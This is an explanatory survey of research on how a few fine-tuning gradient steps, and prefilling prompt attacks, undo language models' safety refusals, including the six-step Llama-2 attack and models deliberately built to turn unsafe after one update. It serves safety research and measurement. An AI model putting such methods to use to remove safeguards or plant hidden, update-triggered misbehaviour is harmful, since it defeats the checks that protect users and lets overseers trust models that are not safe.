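# How Few Gradient Steps Undo a Language Model's Refusals, and How Fine-Tuning Attacks Compare with Prompt Attacks

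## Refusals, gradient steps and the two kinds of attack

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. After pretraining alone, the model will often answer a harmful request as it would any other, so developers train it further to refuse such requests, which produces a safety-trained model. Its refusals depend on the same numerical weights as the rest of its behaviour, and anyone who can continue training those weights can weaken or remove the refusals. Since 2023 researchers have measured how little training this takes and compared this kind of attack with attacks that change only the prompt.

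### How a model comes to refuse

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the prompt and the tokens already written to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the text before it, so an early token affects everything after it. Once an answer has begun "I cannot", a refusal is by far the most likely continuation.

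Safety training changes these probabilities. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate written examples, including refusals. They often follow it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the kind that people prefer more likely. The resulting refusals are quite formulaic. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat, the safety-trained version of a seven-billion-weight model from Meta, opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of harmful test requests. The base model, which had only been pretrained, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers supplied the opening words "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the base model continue, it gave harmful answers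 to only 2.1%. Supplying the first words of an answer is called prefilling. Attackers prefill an opening that agrees to help.

To see where in an answer safety training had changed the model, Qi and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of the two versions position by position. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions p and q over the vocabulary is

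D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) ),

with the sum running over every token v. Identical distributions score 0. If p splits 90 to 10 between two tokens and q splits 10 to 90, the divergence is about 1.76 in natural logarithms. On harmful answers, the safety-trained model diverged strongly from the base model over the first few tokens and much less after that. The paper's name for this pattern is shallow safety alignment, and it offers a reason for it. People do not naturally write training examples that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. During RLHF, a model that already opens with refusals almost never produces a harmful opening for the training to penalise.

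### What one gradient step does

A gradient step is one update of the weights. The training program takes a batch of examples, each a prompt with a target answer, and computes the loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target, added up over the target's tokens. An improbable target produces a large loss. The program then works out the gradient, which records for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Plain gradient descent moves every weight the opposite way:

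θ′ = θ − α · g

Here θ is all the weights, g is the gradient and α is the step size, also called the learning rate. The procedure is the same whether the target answers are refusals or instructions for a crime.

"One step" therefore has no fixed size. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) defines a step by the formula above and applies it once to Mistral-7B, an open model, using 32 harmless examples. With α at 10⁻⁴, the model's safety scores hardly changed, but at 10⁻³ the single step made the model produce degenerate output.

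The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns a gradient into a change in the weights, matters at least as much. Most language models are trained with Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014) or a close variant. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step each average contains a single gradient, so after Adam corrects for starting the averages at zero, the ratio is g/√(g²), which is plus or minus one. Each weight therefore moves up or down by almost exactly the learning rate α, however small its gradient, unless the gradient is so close to zero that a tiny constant in the denominator matters.

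In a model with seven billion weights, with a gradient of overall length 1 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, one step of plain gradient descent moves the weights a total distance of 0.00002. Adam's first step moves them about 1.7, more than 80,000 times as far. Distance in weight space does not translate directly into changed behaviour, but a result for "one step at learning rate 10⁻⁴" means little unless the optimiser is known.

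Many fine-tuning runs leave the original weights unchanged. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. A layer that computed h = Wx now computes h = Wx + BAx, and only A and B change. If W is a square matrix with 4,096 rows, it has about 16.8 million entries, while A and B at rank 16 have about 131,000 in total. On the 175-billion-weight GPT-3, the method cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish used LoRA to fine-tune a 70-billion-weight model on one graphics processor. Because B starts at zero, the gradient for A is also zero at first, so the first step changes only B.

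Reports of these experiments also mix up three different counts. The number of training examples is the size of the dataset. A pass, or epoch, is one run through all of it. The number of gradient steps is the number of passes multiplied by the number of batches in each pass. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, and Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, both fine-tuned models on 100 harmful examples, yet one run on a seven-billion-weight model took twice as many steps as the other:

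| Run | Examples | Batch size | Passes | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, 10 harmful examples on Llama-2 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Qi and colleagues, 100 harmful examples on Llama-2 | 100 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Yang and colleagues, 7B models | 100 | 128 | 25 | 25 |
| Yang and colleagues, 13B models | 100 | 128 | 15 | 15 |
| Qi and colleagues, harmless Alpaca data | about 50,000 | 128 | 1 | about 400 |

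The batch size in *Shadow Alignment* was larger than the dataset, so each pass through the data took one gradient step. Alpaca, in the last row, is a public set of ordinary instructions and answers.

### Who can carry out each kind of attack

A fine-tuning attack is further training that removes or weakens a model's refusals. A prompt attack is an input, written by hand or found by automated search, that gets a harmful answer from a model without changing its weights. In their survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) likewise require a fine-tuning attack to act through a weight update. Prefilling is a prompt attack because it doesn't change the weights. Benign fine-tuning, which uses data with no harmful content, can also weaken refusals, even when there is no attacker.

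Someone who has downloaded open weights can do all of this. They choose the data, the optimiser, the step size and the number of steps, and can also edit the model's internal activations directly. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for this kind of tampering, points out that the original developer cannot screen the data or repair the model afterwards. The survey also describes an attack in which the attacker publishes a LoRA adapter and other people install it.

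A customer of a fine-tuning service has less freedom. The provider keeps the weights, runs the training on data that the customer uploads, and can screen that data first. Services differ in how much else the customer controls. When Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) attacked GPT-4 through OpenAI's service in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, the only training setting they could change was the number of passes over the data. Customers of that service could hardly have specified an attack of exactly one step. OpenAI's reference page *Methods* also lists batch size and a multiplier on the learning rate. A newer service, from Thinking Machines, gives customers much more control. In its *TrainingClient*, computing gradients and applying an Adam update are separate commands, so a customer can stop after one step.

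An ordinary user can only send prompts and, where the provider allows it, prefill the start of the model's reply. In 2024 Qi and colleagues noted that Anthropic's interface for its Claude models allowed prefilling.

### Refusing less and doing more harm

Researchers report the outcome of an attack as a harmful-response rate. Many papers call this the attack success rate, a name that covers several different measurements.

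The simplest way to measure an attack's success is to search each answer for refusal phrases. Lermen and colleagues did this and, for their fine-tuned 70B model on one of their two tests, added a human reader. Another method uses a second model as a judge. In the 2023 experiments of Qi and colleagues, GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and the harmful-response rate counted only the 5s. Zhan and colleagues had a person sort answers into fully harmful, partially harmful and not harmful, and counted the first two classes as successes. Partially harmful answers comply while advising against the act, so they might not count as successes in a paper that accepts only the top score.

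Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, argue that much of the literature on prompt attacks has overstated its success by treating any answer without a refusal as harmful. They tried to reproduce a published attack with a claimed success rate of 43% against GPT-4, and got mostly vacuous or incoherent text. Their own score has a judge model decide whether the answer refused (1 or 0) and rate how specific and how convincing it was, each on a five-point scale converted to run from 0 to 1:

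score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

On StrongREJECT, a refusal scores 0, and so does a compliant answer with nothing usable in it. An answer rated 3 out of 5 for specificity and 5 for convincingness scores 0.75. The researchers compared automated scores with human ratings of 1,361 answers, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Matching refusal phrases overestimated harm by 0.48 on average, and a GPT-4 judge of harmfulness overestimated it by 0.21. The StrongREJECT score was off by 0.01. Most of those answers came from prompt attacks, and the errors may differ in size for fine-tuned models, but phrase matching still counts their compliant but useless answers as harmful.

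Fine-tuned models show the gap. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, a study of layer freezing, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) checked 91,090 answers to harmful requests for refusal phrases and also scored them with Llama-Guard, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe. The two methods disagreed on 9,653 answers (10.6%). In 92% of these disagreements, the answer contained no recognised refusal but Llama-Guard rated it safe. Yang and colleagues also saw the opposite error, in which models opened with a refusal and then answered the question. A fall in refusals to 1% is therefore strong evidence that the safety training has stopped working as intended, but weaker evidence that the other 99% of answers would help anyone do harm.

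### From the 2023 experiments to a single step

Four papers from October and November 2023 showed that small fine-tuning runs remove refusals. Qi and colleagues raised the harmful-response rate of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo from 1.8% to 88.8% with 10 examples, for less than 20 cents, and that of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 0.3% to 50.0% in five gradient steps. One pass over the harmless Alpaca data raised the same Llama model's rate to 16.1%. Yang and colleagues attacked eight open models from five organisations, which violated safety rules on 0% to 25.5% of 200 test questions before training and on 98% to 99.5% afterwards. Lermen and colleagues spent under $200 fine-tuning Llama 2-Chat 70B, which cut its refusals from 744 to five on 783 harmful requests, with no loss on two tests of general ability. Zhan and colleagues showed that GPT-4, the strongest model at the time, was no safer. Fine-tuning on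 340 examples raised its harmful-response rate from 6.8% to 94.9% on 59 test prompts. The initial 6.8% was four prompts, and one of them was a request for tax advice, which suggests that such test sets define harm loosely.

Newer models have the same weakness. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples was enough to raise a safety-trained Llama 3 model's attack success rate to 75.4%. Hossain and colleagues searched for the most harmful attack on each of 21 open-weight models, allowing at most a 10% relative drop in the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Every model ended with a StrongREJECT score above 0.74.

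None of this settles what a single gradient step can do, and the answer may depend on the model. For an ordinary safety-trained model, the kind that companies release, the question is whether one step can turn most refusals into harmful answers while leaving the model otherwise usable. In one of the 2023 attacks by Qi and colleagues, three steps on ten examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful-response rate from 0% to 54.2%. Bakman and colleagues deliberately trained fragile models to behave safely until their weights are next updated, and leave open whether the same fragility ever arises by accident. Other models have undergone unlearning, which is meant to remove dangerous or private knowledge, whereas training a model to refuse leaves that knowledge in place. If unlearning has only suppressed the knowledge, a single step might bring it back.

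## Six gradient steps on Llama-2: how quickly refusals collapse

The best-known step-by-step measurement is from June 2024, when Qi and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat and reported its harmful-response rate after two, four and six gradient steps. Meta released the model in July 2023, so the result is old, but later explanations of why refusals are so easy to remove still start from it.

The researchers reused the 100 harmful instructions and answers from the 2023 attack. They trained in batches of 64 with the AdamW optimizer at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. They tested on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. GPT-4 Turbo scored the answers, and as in 2023, only those with the top harm score counted as harmful.

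| Gradient steps | Harmful-response rate | Harmful answers out of 330 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 5 |
| 2 | 22.4% | 74 |
| 4 | 76.4% | 252 |
| 6 | 87.9% | 290 |

Qi and colleagues reported the percentages, and the counts are calculated from the size of the benchmark. They gave no figure for step one, and the curve bends too sharply to estimate it from the neighbouring figures. The share of benchmark prompts that received harmful answers rose by more than 50 percentage points between the second and fourth steps. The full attack made 25 passes through the data and ended at 88.9%, one percentage point higher than after step six.

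The rates for individual steps have no error bars. With 330 test prompts, sampling error is about five percentage points either way for rates near 50%, far smaller than the 54-point jump. A more serious limitation is that all the rates come from one model and one set of training settings.

### Where in the answer the training acts

To find out why so few steps were enough, Qi and colleagues broke the training loss down by token position. On the 100 harmful answers, the original chat model's loss and gradients were much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. After a few steps of fine-tuning, they generated answers to the test instructions with the fine-tuned model and compared its next-token probabilities with the original model's. The KL divergence between the two was largest at the start of the answer.

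The pattern follows from how the loss works. A language model computes a raw score for every token, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. If a training example's next token has probability p, the derivative of log p with respect to that token's logit is 1 − p. The derivative is therefore 0.97 for a token with probability 0.03, but only 0.05 for one with probability 0.95. A safety-trained model assigns a very low probability to the opening of a harmful answer. Once that opening is in the context, the words that follow are much easier to predict, so they produce smaller gradients.

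Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) turned this into a proof about safety training in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. If the base model continues any refusal, once begun, with near-certain tokens, the gradient from the refusal's later tokens is close to zero. They show by induction that it stays small through a limited number of sufficiently small updates. Safety training therefore changes the opening of the refusal and leaves the rest almost unchanged. The proof covers supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

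Real models only roughly meet the assumption. Lyu and colleagues measured next-token probabilities in the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probabilities rose steeply over the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5 rather than near 1. At 0.5, the gradient on a token's logit is still half its maximum, so later tokens contribute a weaker gradient but not a vanishing one. The same must hold when an attacker trains the model in the opposite direction.

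*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers another reason for the concentration, which is that the model's processing of early tokens affects every later prediction, so the weights involved receive gradient from many terms of the loss. But this is true of any text, so it cannot explain why the opening of a refusal is more exposed than the opening of a recipe.

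The batch gradient is a sum over all tokens, and the largest terms tend to determine its sign. Tokens at the start of an answer have large gradients, so they largely determine which way the weights move. Under Adam, they do not make the first step any larger.

### How much of a refusal lies in its opening

If safety training mostly changes the first few tokens, then supplying those tokens by hand should reproduce much of its effect. Qi and colleagues' prefilling experiment on the Llama-2 base model supports this. Starting the response with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the harmful-response rate from 68.6% to 2.1%. Shorter openings also lowered the rate, to 14.4% with "I apologize" and 8.1% with "I am unable". For the base version of Google's Gemma-7B, the longest opening cut the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both base models had learned from ordinary text that people who begin by declining usually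 go on declining.

The released chat models used such openings almost every time. Gemma's chat version began with "I am unable" on 96.7% of the test instructions, and Llama-2-7B-Chat used its two stock phrases on 96.1%.

With its weights unchanged, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful answers 42.1% of the time when its response was prefilled with the first five tokens of a harmful answer. The rate rose to 51.5% with ten tokens and 57.0% with forty.

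An extreme case shows why this is a weakness. Write the probability of a harmful answer h to a request x as a product:

P(h | x) = P(first token | x) × P(the rest | x, first token)

Safety training could drive the first factor to zero and leave the second at one. The model would then pass every ordinary safety test, because it would never begin a harmful answer, but an attacker who restored the first factor would get the whole answer back. No real model is this extreme, but the closer a model comes to this case, the shallower its safety alignment is.

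The prefilling results are more informative than the large KL divergence on the first tokens after the attack. That divergence is not surprising, because any model that switches from refusing to complying must change how its answers begin, whatever the cause. In the prefilling experiments, the researchers changed only the opening. Forty prefilled tokens produced harmful answers to 57.0% of the instructions, whereas six gradient steps reached 87.9% with no prefilling. The 31-point gap suggests that fine-tuning also changes what the model does after the opening, though the comparison is rough, partly because the prefilled words came from a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

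### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a harmful request leaves the model with a probability of 0.96 for a first token that begins a refusal, such as "I", and 0.03 for one that begins a compliant answer, such as "Sure". (The 0.96 has nothing to do with the 96.1% above, which is a share of answers and not the probability of a token.) The log-odds gap between the two tokens is

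m = ln(0.96 / 0.03) = ln 32 ≈ 3.47

Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, the model refuses as long as m is above zero. An update that lowers m by 3 leaves it at 0.47, so the model still refuses, but one that lowers it by 3.5 makes the model comply.

Training on an example that begins with "Sure" closes this gap by raising the logit for "Sure" and lowering the logit for "I". The gradients for these logits have magnitudes of 0.97 and 0.96, respectively. The loss on "Sure" is −ln 0.03, or about 3.5, compared with 0.69 for a later token that already has a probability of 0.5.

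How far one step moves the gap follows from a first-order approximation. In the form given in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), a weight change Δθ changes the log-probability of an answer by the inner product of Δθ with the gradient of that log-probability, plus an error that grows with the square of the step's length. The gap is a difference between two log-probabilities, so the same rule applies to it:

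m′ ≈ m + ∇m · Δθ

For plain gradient descent Δθ is −αg, with g the gradient of the training loss. The gap therefore narrows when ∇m and g point in similar directions, that is, when the weights that raise the training loss also raise the model's preference for refusing. On the first step of Adam, each weight moves by α against the sign of its gradient, which gives

m′ ≈ m − α · Σ sign(gᵢ) · ∂m/∂θᵢ

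with the sum running over all weights. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, closing a gap of 3.47 in one step would need a sum of about 173,000. Spread over seven billion weights, that is an average of 0.000025 per weight. Such a small average shows how a tiny learning rate can produce a large change in behaviour, though not whether any real model changes that much in its first step.

The attack trains on 100 requests and is tested on 330 others, so the formula must also explain why the effect carries over. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, developed a decomposition for this. For plain gradient descent, the change in the log-probabilities on a new prompt x′ after one step on a training example (x, y) is approximately

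Δ log π(x′) ≈ −α · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

G is the training error in the logits, and A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. K measures how much the two prompts rely on the same weights. When K is large, training on one prompt changes the model's output on the other almost as much. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the formula only to the first token, on the grounds that this token largely determines whether the model refuses. If a model opens its answer to nearly every harmful request with the same few words, K is presumably large across those requests, because the same computation produces the opening. Nobody has measured this directly for the six-step attack.

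### Why the curve is steep

Different requests start with different gaps, so they flip at different steps. Suppose, again purely as an illustration, that each step lowers every gap by exactly 1:

| Refusing token | Complying token | Gap | Step at which the greedy choice flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.15 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.08 | 2.42 | 3 |
| 0.96 | 0.03 | 3.47 | 4 |
| 0.98 | 0.015 | 4.18 | 5 |
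| 0.995 | 0.003 | 5.80 | 6 |

Before training, all five requests count as refused, so they would get the same result on a safety test. Raising the probability of the refusing token from 0.96 to 0.995 adds only two steps before the refusal flips, though it looks like a big gain in safety. If most of a benchmark's prompts have similar gaps, most of them flip at around the same time, and the harmful-response rate rises sharply.

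The sampling method makes the switch from refusal to compliance more abrupt. Qi and colleagues sampled from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities, after a slight adjustment, add up to at least 0.6, instead of using greedy decoding. When the refusing token has more than 60% of the probability, it is the only candidate. In the two-token example, both outcomes are possible only when the gap is within about 0.4 of zero. Outside that range, the procedure behaves like greedy decoding.

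*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) gives a more general reason for the slow start and the sudden rise. It derives a formula for how much a small change in the logits changes the probability of a safe answer. The formula sums contributions from every position in the answer, and each contribution includes the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the answer will be safe, given the text so far. This factor is about 0.015 at p = 0.985 and 0.25 at p = 0.5, which is 17 times as large. The same change in the logits therefore has much less effect when the model is almost certain to refuse than when it is about as likely to comply as to refuse.

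The measurements on Llama-2 fit this quite well. Converted to log-odds, the harmful-response rates at zero, two, four and six steps are −4.18, −1.24, 1.17 and 1.98. The log-odds rose by 2.9 in the first two steps, 2.4 in the next two and 0.8 in the last two. On this scale there is no sudden jump between steps two and four, since the attack made at least as much progress in its first two steps, when most answers were still refusals. This is only a rough check, because the conversion treats a share of prompts as if it were the probability for a single prompt. The slowdown at the end may partly reflect the judge, since the harmful-response rate excludes compliant answers that score 4.

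### Testing the explanation

Refusals may collapse quickly because they depend on their first few tokens. This explanation would be less likely if a model became harmful while the openings of its answers hardly changed, or if a model whose safety training reaches deep into the answer lost its refusals just as fast.

There is some evidence that fine-tuning undoes refusals by changing the first few tokens of an answer, and some that it also affects what comes later. Yang and colleagues saw fine-tuned models open with a refusal and then answer the question anyway. Lyu and colleagues found that even models with unaltered weights can open with a refusal and produce harmful content well into the answer. Qi and colleagues extended Llama-2's safety training with examples that begin harmfully and then recover, but fine-tuning on harmful data still weakened its refusals, though less completely. A training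 loss that kept the first five tokens close to the original model's blocked most of the same attack, which is the most direct sign that the opening matters.

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on two harmless tasks, summarising conversations and turning questions into database queries. After 10 steps, the harmful-response rate had risen from 1.5% to 22.1% with the first task and 13.6% with the second. After more than 600 steps, it had reached only 25.5% and 14.9%. Most of the increase came in those first 10 steps, when the gradients on the first tokens were largest. The researchers suggest that the chat model usually opens ordinary answers with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the training answers begin without one, and that training the model to drop the phrase also disrupts how it opens refusals.

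If so, gentler first steps should help, and they did with harmless data. Raising the learning rate gradually over the first 10 steps cut the final rate from 23.4% to 3.8% on the summaries and from 15.4% to 3.3% on the database queries. This warm-up made almost no difference with the 100 harmful examples, where the rate was 89.4% with it and 88.9% without. Oversized early steps can therefore explain the accidental damage but not the deliberate attack, in which every batch pushes the model towards compliance and a slow start only delays the result.

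A rival theory attributes the collapse to the shape of the loss surface. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) consider fine-tuning on tasks unrelated to safety. They assume that the first updates barely affect the few directions in weight space on which safety depends, and that the curvature of the training loss then bends the path towards those directions. From this they prove that, early in training, the loss of alignment grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. At that rate, doubling the time would multiply it by 16.

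The theory doesn't explain the six-step attack, because its assumption about the first updates fails when harmful examples push directly against refusals from the first batch. It could apply to harmless data, but the warm-up result doesn't fit it well. Most of the refusals survived hundreds of steps at full learning rate after the warm-up, which should have been plenty of time for the path to bend. The comparison isn't exact, since Springer and colleagues measure alignment by log-probability and not by harmful answers.

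*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested the role of refusal words by changing token scores directly. It compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B with its safety-trained version and identified the 50 tokens whose probability had risen most, among them "I", "cannot" and "but". Raising these tokens' scores during generation cut the harmful-response rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while blocking them increased it only to 41.5%. Raising or blocking random tokens changed the rate little. So refusal words are enough to make an answer safe, but removing them does not make most answers harmful. Because the intervention covered the whole answer, it is stronger evidence that particular words matter than that the first position does.

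Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of a safety-trained Llama-3.1-8B to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to copies of the model fine-tuned on 5 to 100 harmful examples. Given one prompt of each kind, the classifier still ranked the harmful one higher between 89% and 99.7% of the time. When the researchers replaced the activations at a single, sufficiently deep layer with those of the original model, the refusals returned. Fine-tuning had evidently preserved the internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests but broken its link to the model's answer, as one would expect if a few steps are enough to undo refusals.

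That finding is less specific to safety training than it looks, because base models separated the two kinds of prompt almost as well. It also locates the damage by layer rather than by token. The two accounts are compatible, since a change in the middle layers can change the first word of the output, but neither implies the other.

### Whether newer models behave the same way

*A2D* (2025) found the same early concentration in two diffusion language models, LLaDA-Instruct and LLaDA-1.5, which start from blanked-out text and fill it in over many rounds, not necessarily from left to right. The safety-trained models differed most from their base model in the earliest rounds, regardless of the order in which they filled in the text. This suggests that the weak point is whatever the model writes first, even if it isn't at the start of the answer.

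Two papers from late 2026 show that the pattern can be avoided. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models that reason in writing before they answer, and on safety data its model stays far from the base model at later positions too. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model write an assessment of the user's intent before it decides. The divergence then spreads over the assessment, peaks around the token that states the decision, and fades. The critical point comes later in the text but still exists, so an attacker might be able to train against the decision token instead. KL curves don't measure how many gradient steps either model would withstand.

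Nobody appears to have repeated the count at two, four and six steps on a newer released chat model. Huang and colleagues came closest. They safety-trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B themselves, then fine-tuned them on unsafe answers and tracked the share of safe answers over the steps. That share fell rapidly back to its level before the safety training, however long that training had lasted. But their models had much simpler training than a commercial chat model, so the number of steps doesn't apply to those models.

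Two studies of newer chat models measured fine-tuning in passes through the data or in training examples, not in gradient steps. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples. The model's confidence in the 50 safety tokens and its share of safe answers declined together over repeated passes through the data. Lee and colleagues found that six chat models from four families, with 7 to 14 billion weights, refused almost nothing after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. Newer models of this size therefore probably also lose their refusals quickly, but these results do not show how many steps it takes.

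Huang and colleagues also varied how uniform the refusals were, using four safety datasets that ranged from a single fixed refusal template to refusals in many styles. Among models that started out equally safe, those trained on more uniform refusals lost their safety faster, both under harmful fine-tuning and under fine-tuning on harmless instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat, with its two stock refusal phrases, was near the uniform end of that range, so the six-step result may apply less well to models that refuse in more varied ways.

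## What a single gradient step can do

The curve for Llama-2 has no figure for step one, and the published one-step results from other researchers are for very different models. One step on harmless data left an ordinary safety-trained model's safety score almost unchanged. The same step cut safe answers from 95% to 9% in a model deliberately trained to fail after its next update. In models that had undergone unlearning, one step on harmless biology text restored much of the hazardous knowledge. None of these experiments measured how one step on harmful data affects an ordinary model's refusals.

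### A harmless step on an ordinary model

Bakman and colleagues took one step of plain gradient descent on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, using 32 everyday instructions from Alpaca and a step size of 10⁻⁴. They then used Llama-Guard to rate the model's answers to AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful instructions. The safety score, the share of answers rated safe, fell from 0.975 to 0.973, a difference of one answer in 500.

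Mistral-7B-Instruct held up a little less well, though it kept most of its refusals. Its score fell from 0.852 to 0.809 after the same Alpaca step, and to 0.786 after a step on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The GSM8K drop means about 33 more unsafe answers in 500, and it is probably more than noise, since a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, also rated the answers slightly more harmful.

These results are weak evidence about deliberate attacks. The training examples were harmless, so none of them directly trained the model not to refuse. The step was also tiny. Even a gradient of length 100 would move the weights a total distance of only 0.01, compared with about 1.7 for the first Adam step in the attack on Llama-2.

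A larger step on harmless data did much more damage to Mistral. At a step size of 10⁻³, one update on Dolly, another public set of ordinary instructions, raised its average harm score on AdvBench from 1.62 to 4.24, as rated by GPT-4o-mini on a scale of 1 to 5. This is the paper's closest result to a one-step collapse of refusals in an ordinary model. The same update lowered Llama's score from 1.15 to 1.08.

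It's unclear whether Mistral was still usable afterwards. Bakman and colleagues describe its output as degenerate after the Alpaca step at this size, and the harm scores after that step were low, as expected of gibberish. But in their privacy experiments, Mistral's general-knowledge scores hardly changed after either update. The Dolly result would need to be repeated, with a check that the harmful answers made sense, before it could count as evidence that one step on harmless data can undo a normal model's refusals.

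### Models trained to fail after one step

Bakman and colleagues also made fragile versions of both models. The table gives the AdvBench safety scores of the ordinary and fragile versions after one gradient step at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. For the first Alpaca row, that step used the 32 examples that had also helped train the fragile models.

| Data in the single step | Ordinary Llama | Fragile Llama | Ordinary Mistral | Fragile Mistral |
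|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.975 | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.948 |
| Alpaca, same 32 examples | 0.973 | 0.085 | 0.809 | 0.044 |
| Alpaca, other examples | 0.973 | 0.094 | 0.851 | 0.232 |
| Dolly | 0.987 | 0.223 | 0.788 | 0.080 |
| GSM8K mathematics | 0.975 | 0.923 | 0.786 | 0.853 |

The first row alone doesn't show which models are fragile. The fragile Mistral even scored higher than the ordinary one. After the update, the fragile Mistral's score fell from 0.948 to 0.044, and the fragile Llama's from 0.954 to 0.085. On two other sets of test questions, roughly half of the answers were unsafe.

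Other Alpaca data and Dolly also triggered the failure, so it did not depend on repeating the exact examples. Mathematics problems did little at this step size. But when fragile models were trained and tested at a step size of 10⁻³, the mathematics update raised Llama's average harm score on AdvBench from 1.03 to 4.85 and Mistral's from 1.12 to 4.27. So a user could not rely on the subject of the fine-tuning data to keep such a model safe.

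The effect vanished at a step size of 10⁻⁵ because the training failed to produce a working fragile model. The Llama version trained for that step size scored 0.54 on AdvBench before any update and 0.53 after it, so an ordinary safety test would have caught it at once. The effect did persist at larger step sizes, where the fragile Llama trained for 10⁻⁴ scored below 0.09 in all ten tests between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³.

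Further training on harmless examples did not restore the fragile Llama's safety either. Its safety score was 0.185 after 200 steps on the original 32 examples and 0.317 after 200 steps on other Alpaca examples. Both scores are higher than after one step but far below the starting score of 0.954.

Bakman and colleagues also hid behaviours other than refusals in this way. One fragile Llama answered 54.9% of trivia questions correctly before the update and 6.2% after it. In an example from a blog post about the work, *LLM Misalignment Can be One Gradient Step Away*, the updated model was asked how many apples remain when someone with five gives two away, and it answered seven. In a privacy test, another fragile Llama revealed none of a set of facts about invented authors before the update and all of them afterwards. Its answers about real authors were as accurate as before, so the update had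 not damaged the model generally.

### Why identical answers can hide different gradients

The theorem behind these experiments rests on the fact that two models can give the same output for every input and still have different gradients, so a gradient step on the same data can make them behave differently.

The smallest example has two weights. Let the model be f = w₁w₂x, and train it on one example with x = 1 and a target of 2, using the loss ½(f − 2)². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both multiply to 1, so the two models agree on every possible x. For x = 1 each outputs 1, which is 1 too low. The gradients are

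∂L/∂w₁ = (f − 2) · w₂ · x = −w₂

∂L/∂w₂ = (f − 2) · w₁ · x = −w₁

so each weight moves in proportion to the size of the other one. With a step size of 0.1, one step gives:

| | Balanced weights | Lopsided weights |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 1 → 1.1 | 10 → 10.01 |
| w₂ | 1 → 1.1 | 0.1 → 1.1 |
| Output for x = 1 | 1 → 1.21 | 1 → 11.011 |

One step moves the balanced model a fifth of the way towards the target, while the lopsided model's product grows elevenfold and overshoots the target by nine. The lopsided model overshoots because its small weight is multiplied by its large one, which gives the small weight a large gradient.

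For weights (c, 1/c), the output after the step is

f⁺ = 1.01 + 0.1 · (c² + 1/c²)

Someone who wanted the updated model to output 5 could therefore start from c ≈ 6.31. No choice of c would bring the output below 1.21, because c² + 1/c² is at least 2.

Wider networks remove that limit. If the last two layers compute W₂W₁x, then (W₂A)(A⁻¹W₁)x is the same function for any invertible matrix A, but its gradients depend on A. Bakman and colleagues prove that when the hidden layer has at least two units, A can be chosen so that one gradient step makes the model produce any desired output for a chosen input. The result requires the model to make some error on the update batch, and it excludes a few coincidences, such as the chosen input being exactly orthogonal to the error-weighted sum of the batch. The batch can be harmless and unrelated to the forbidden answer.

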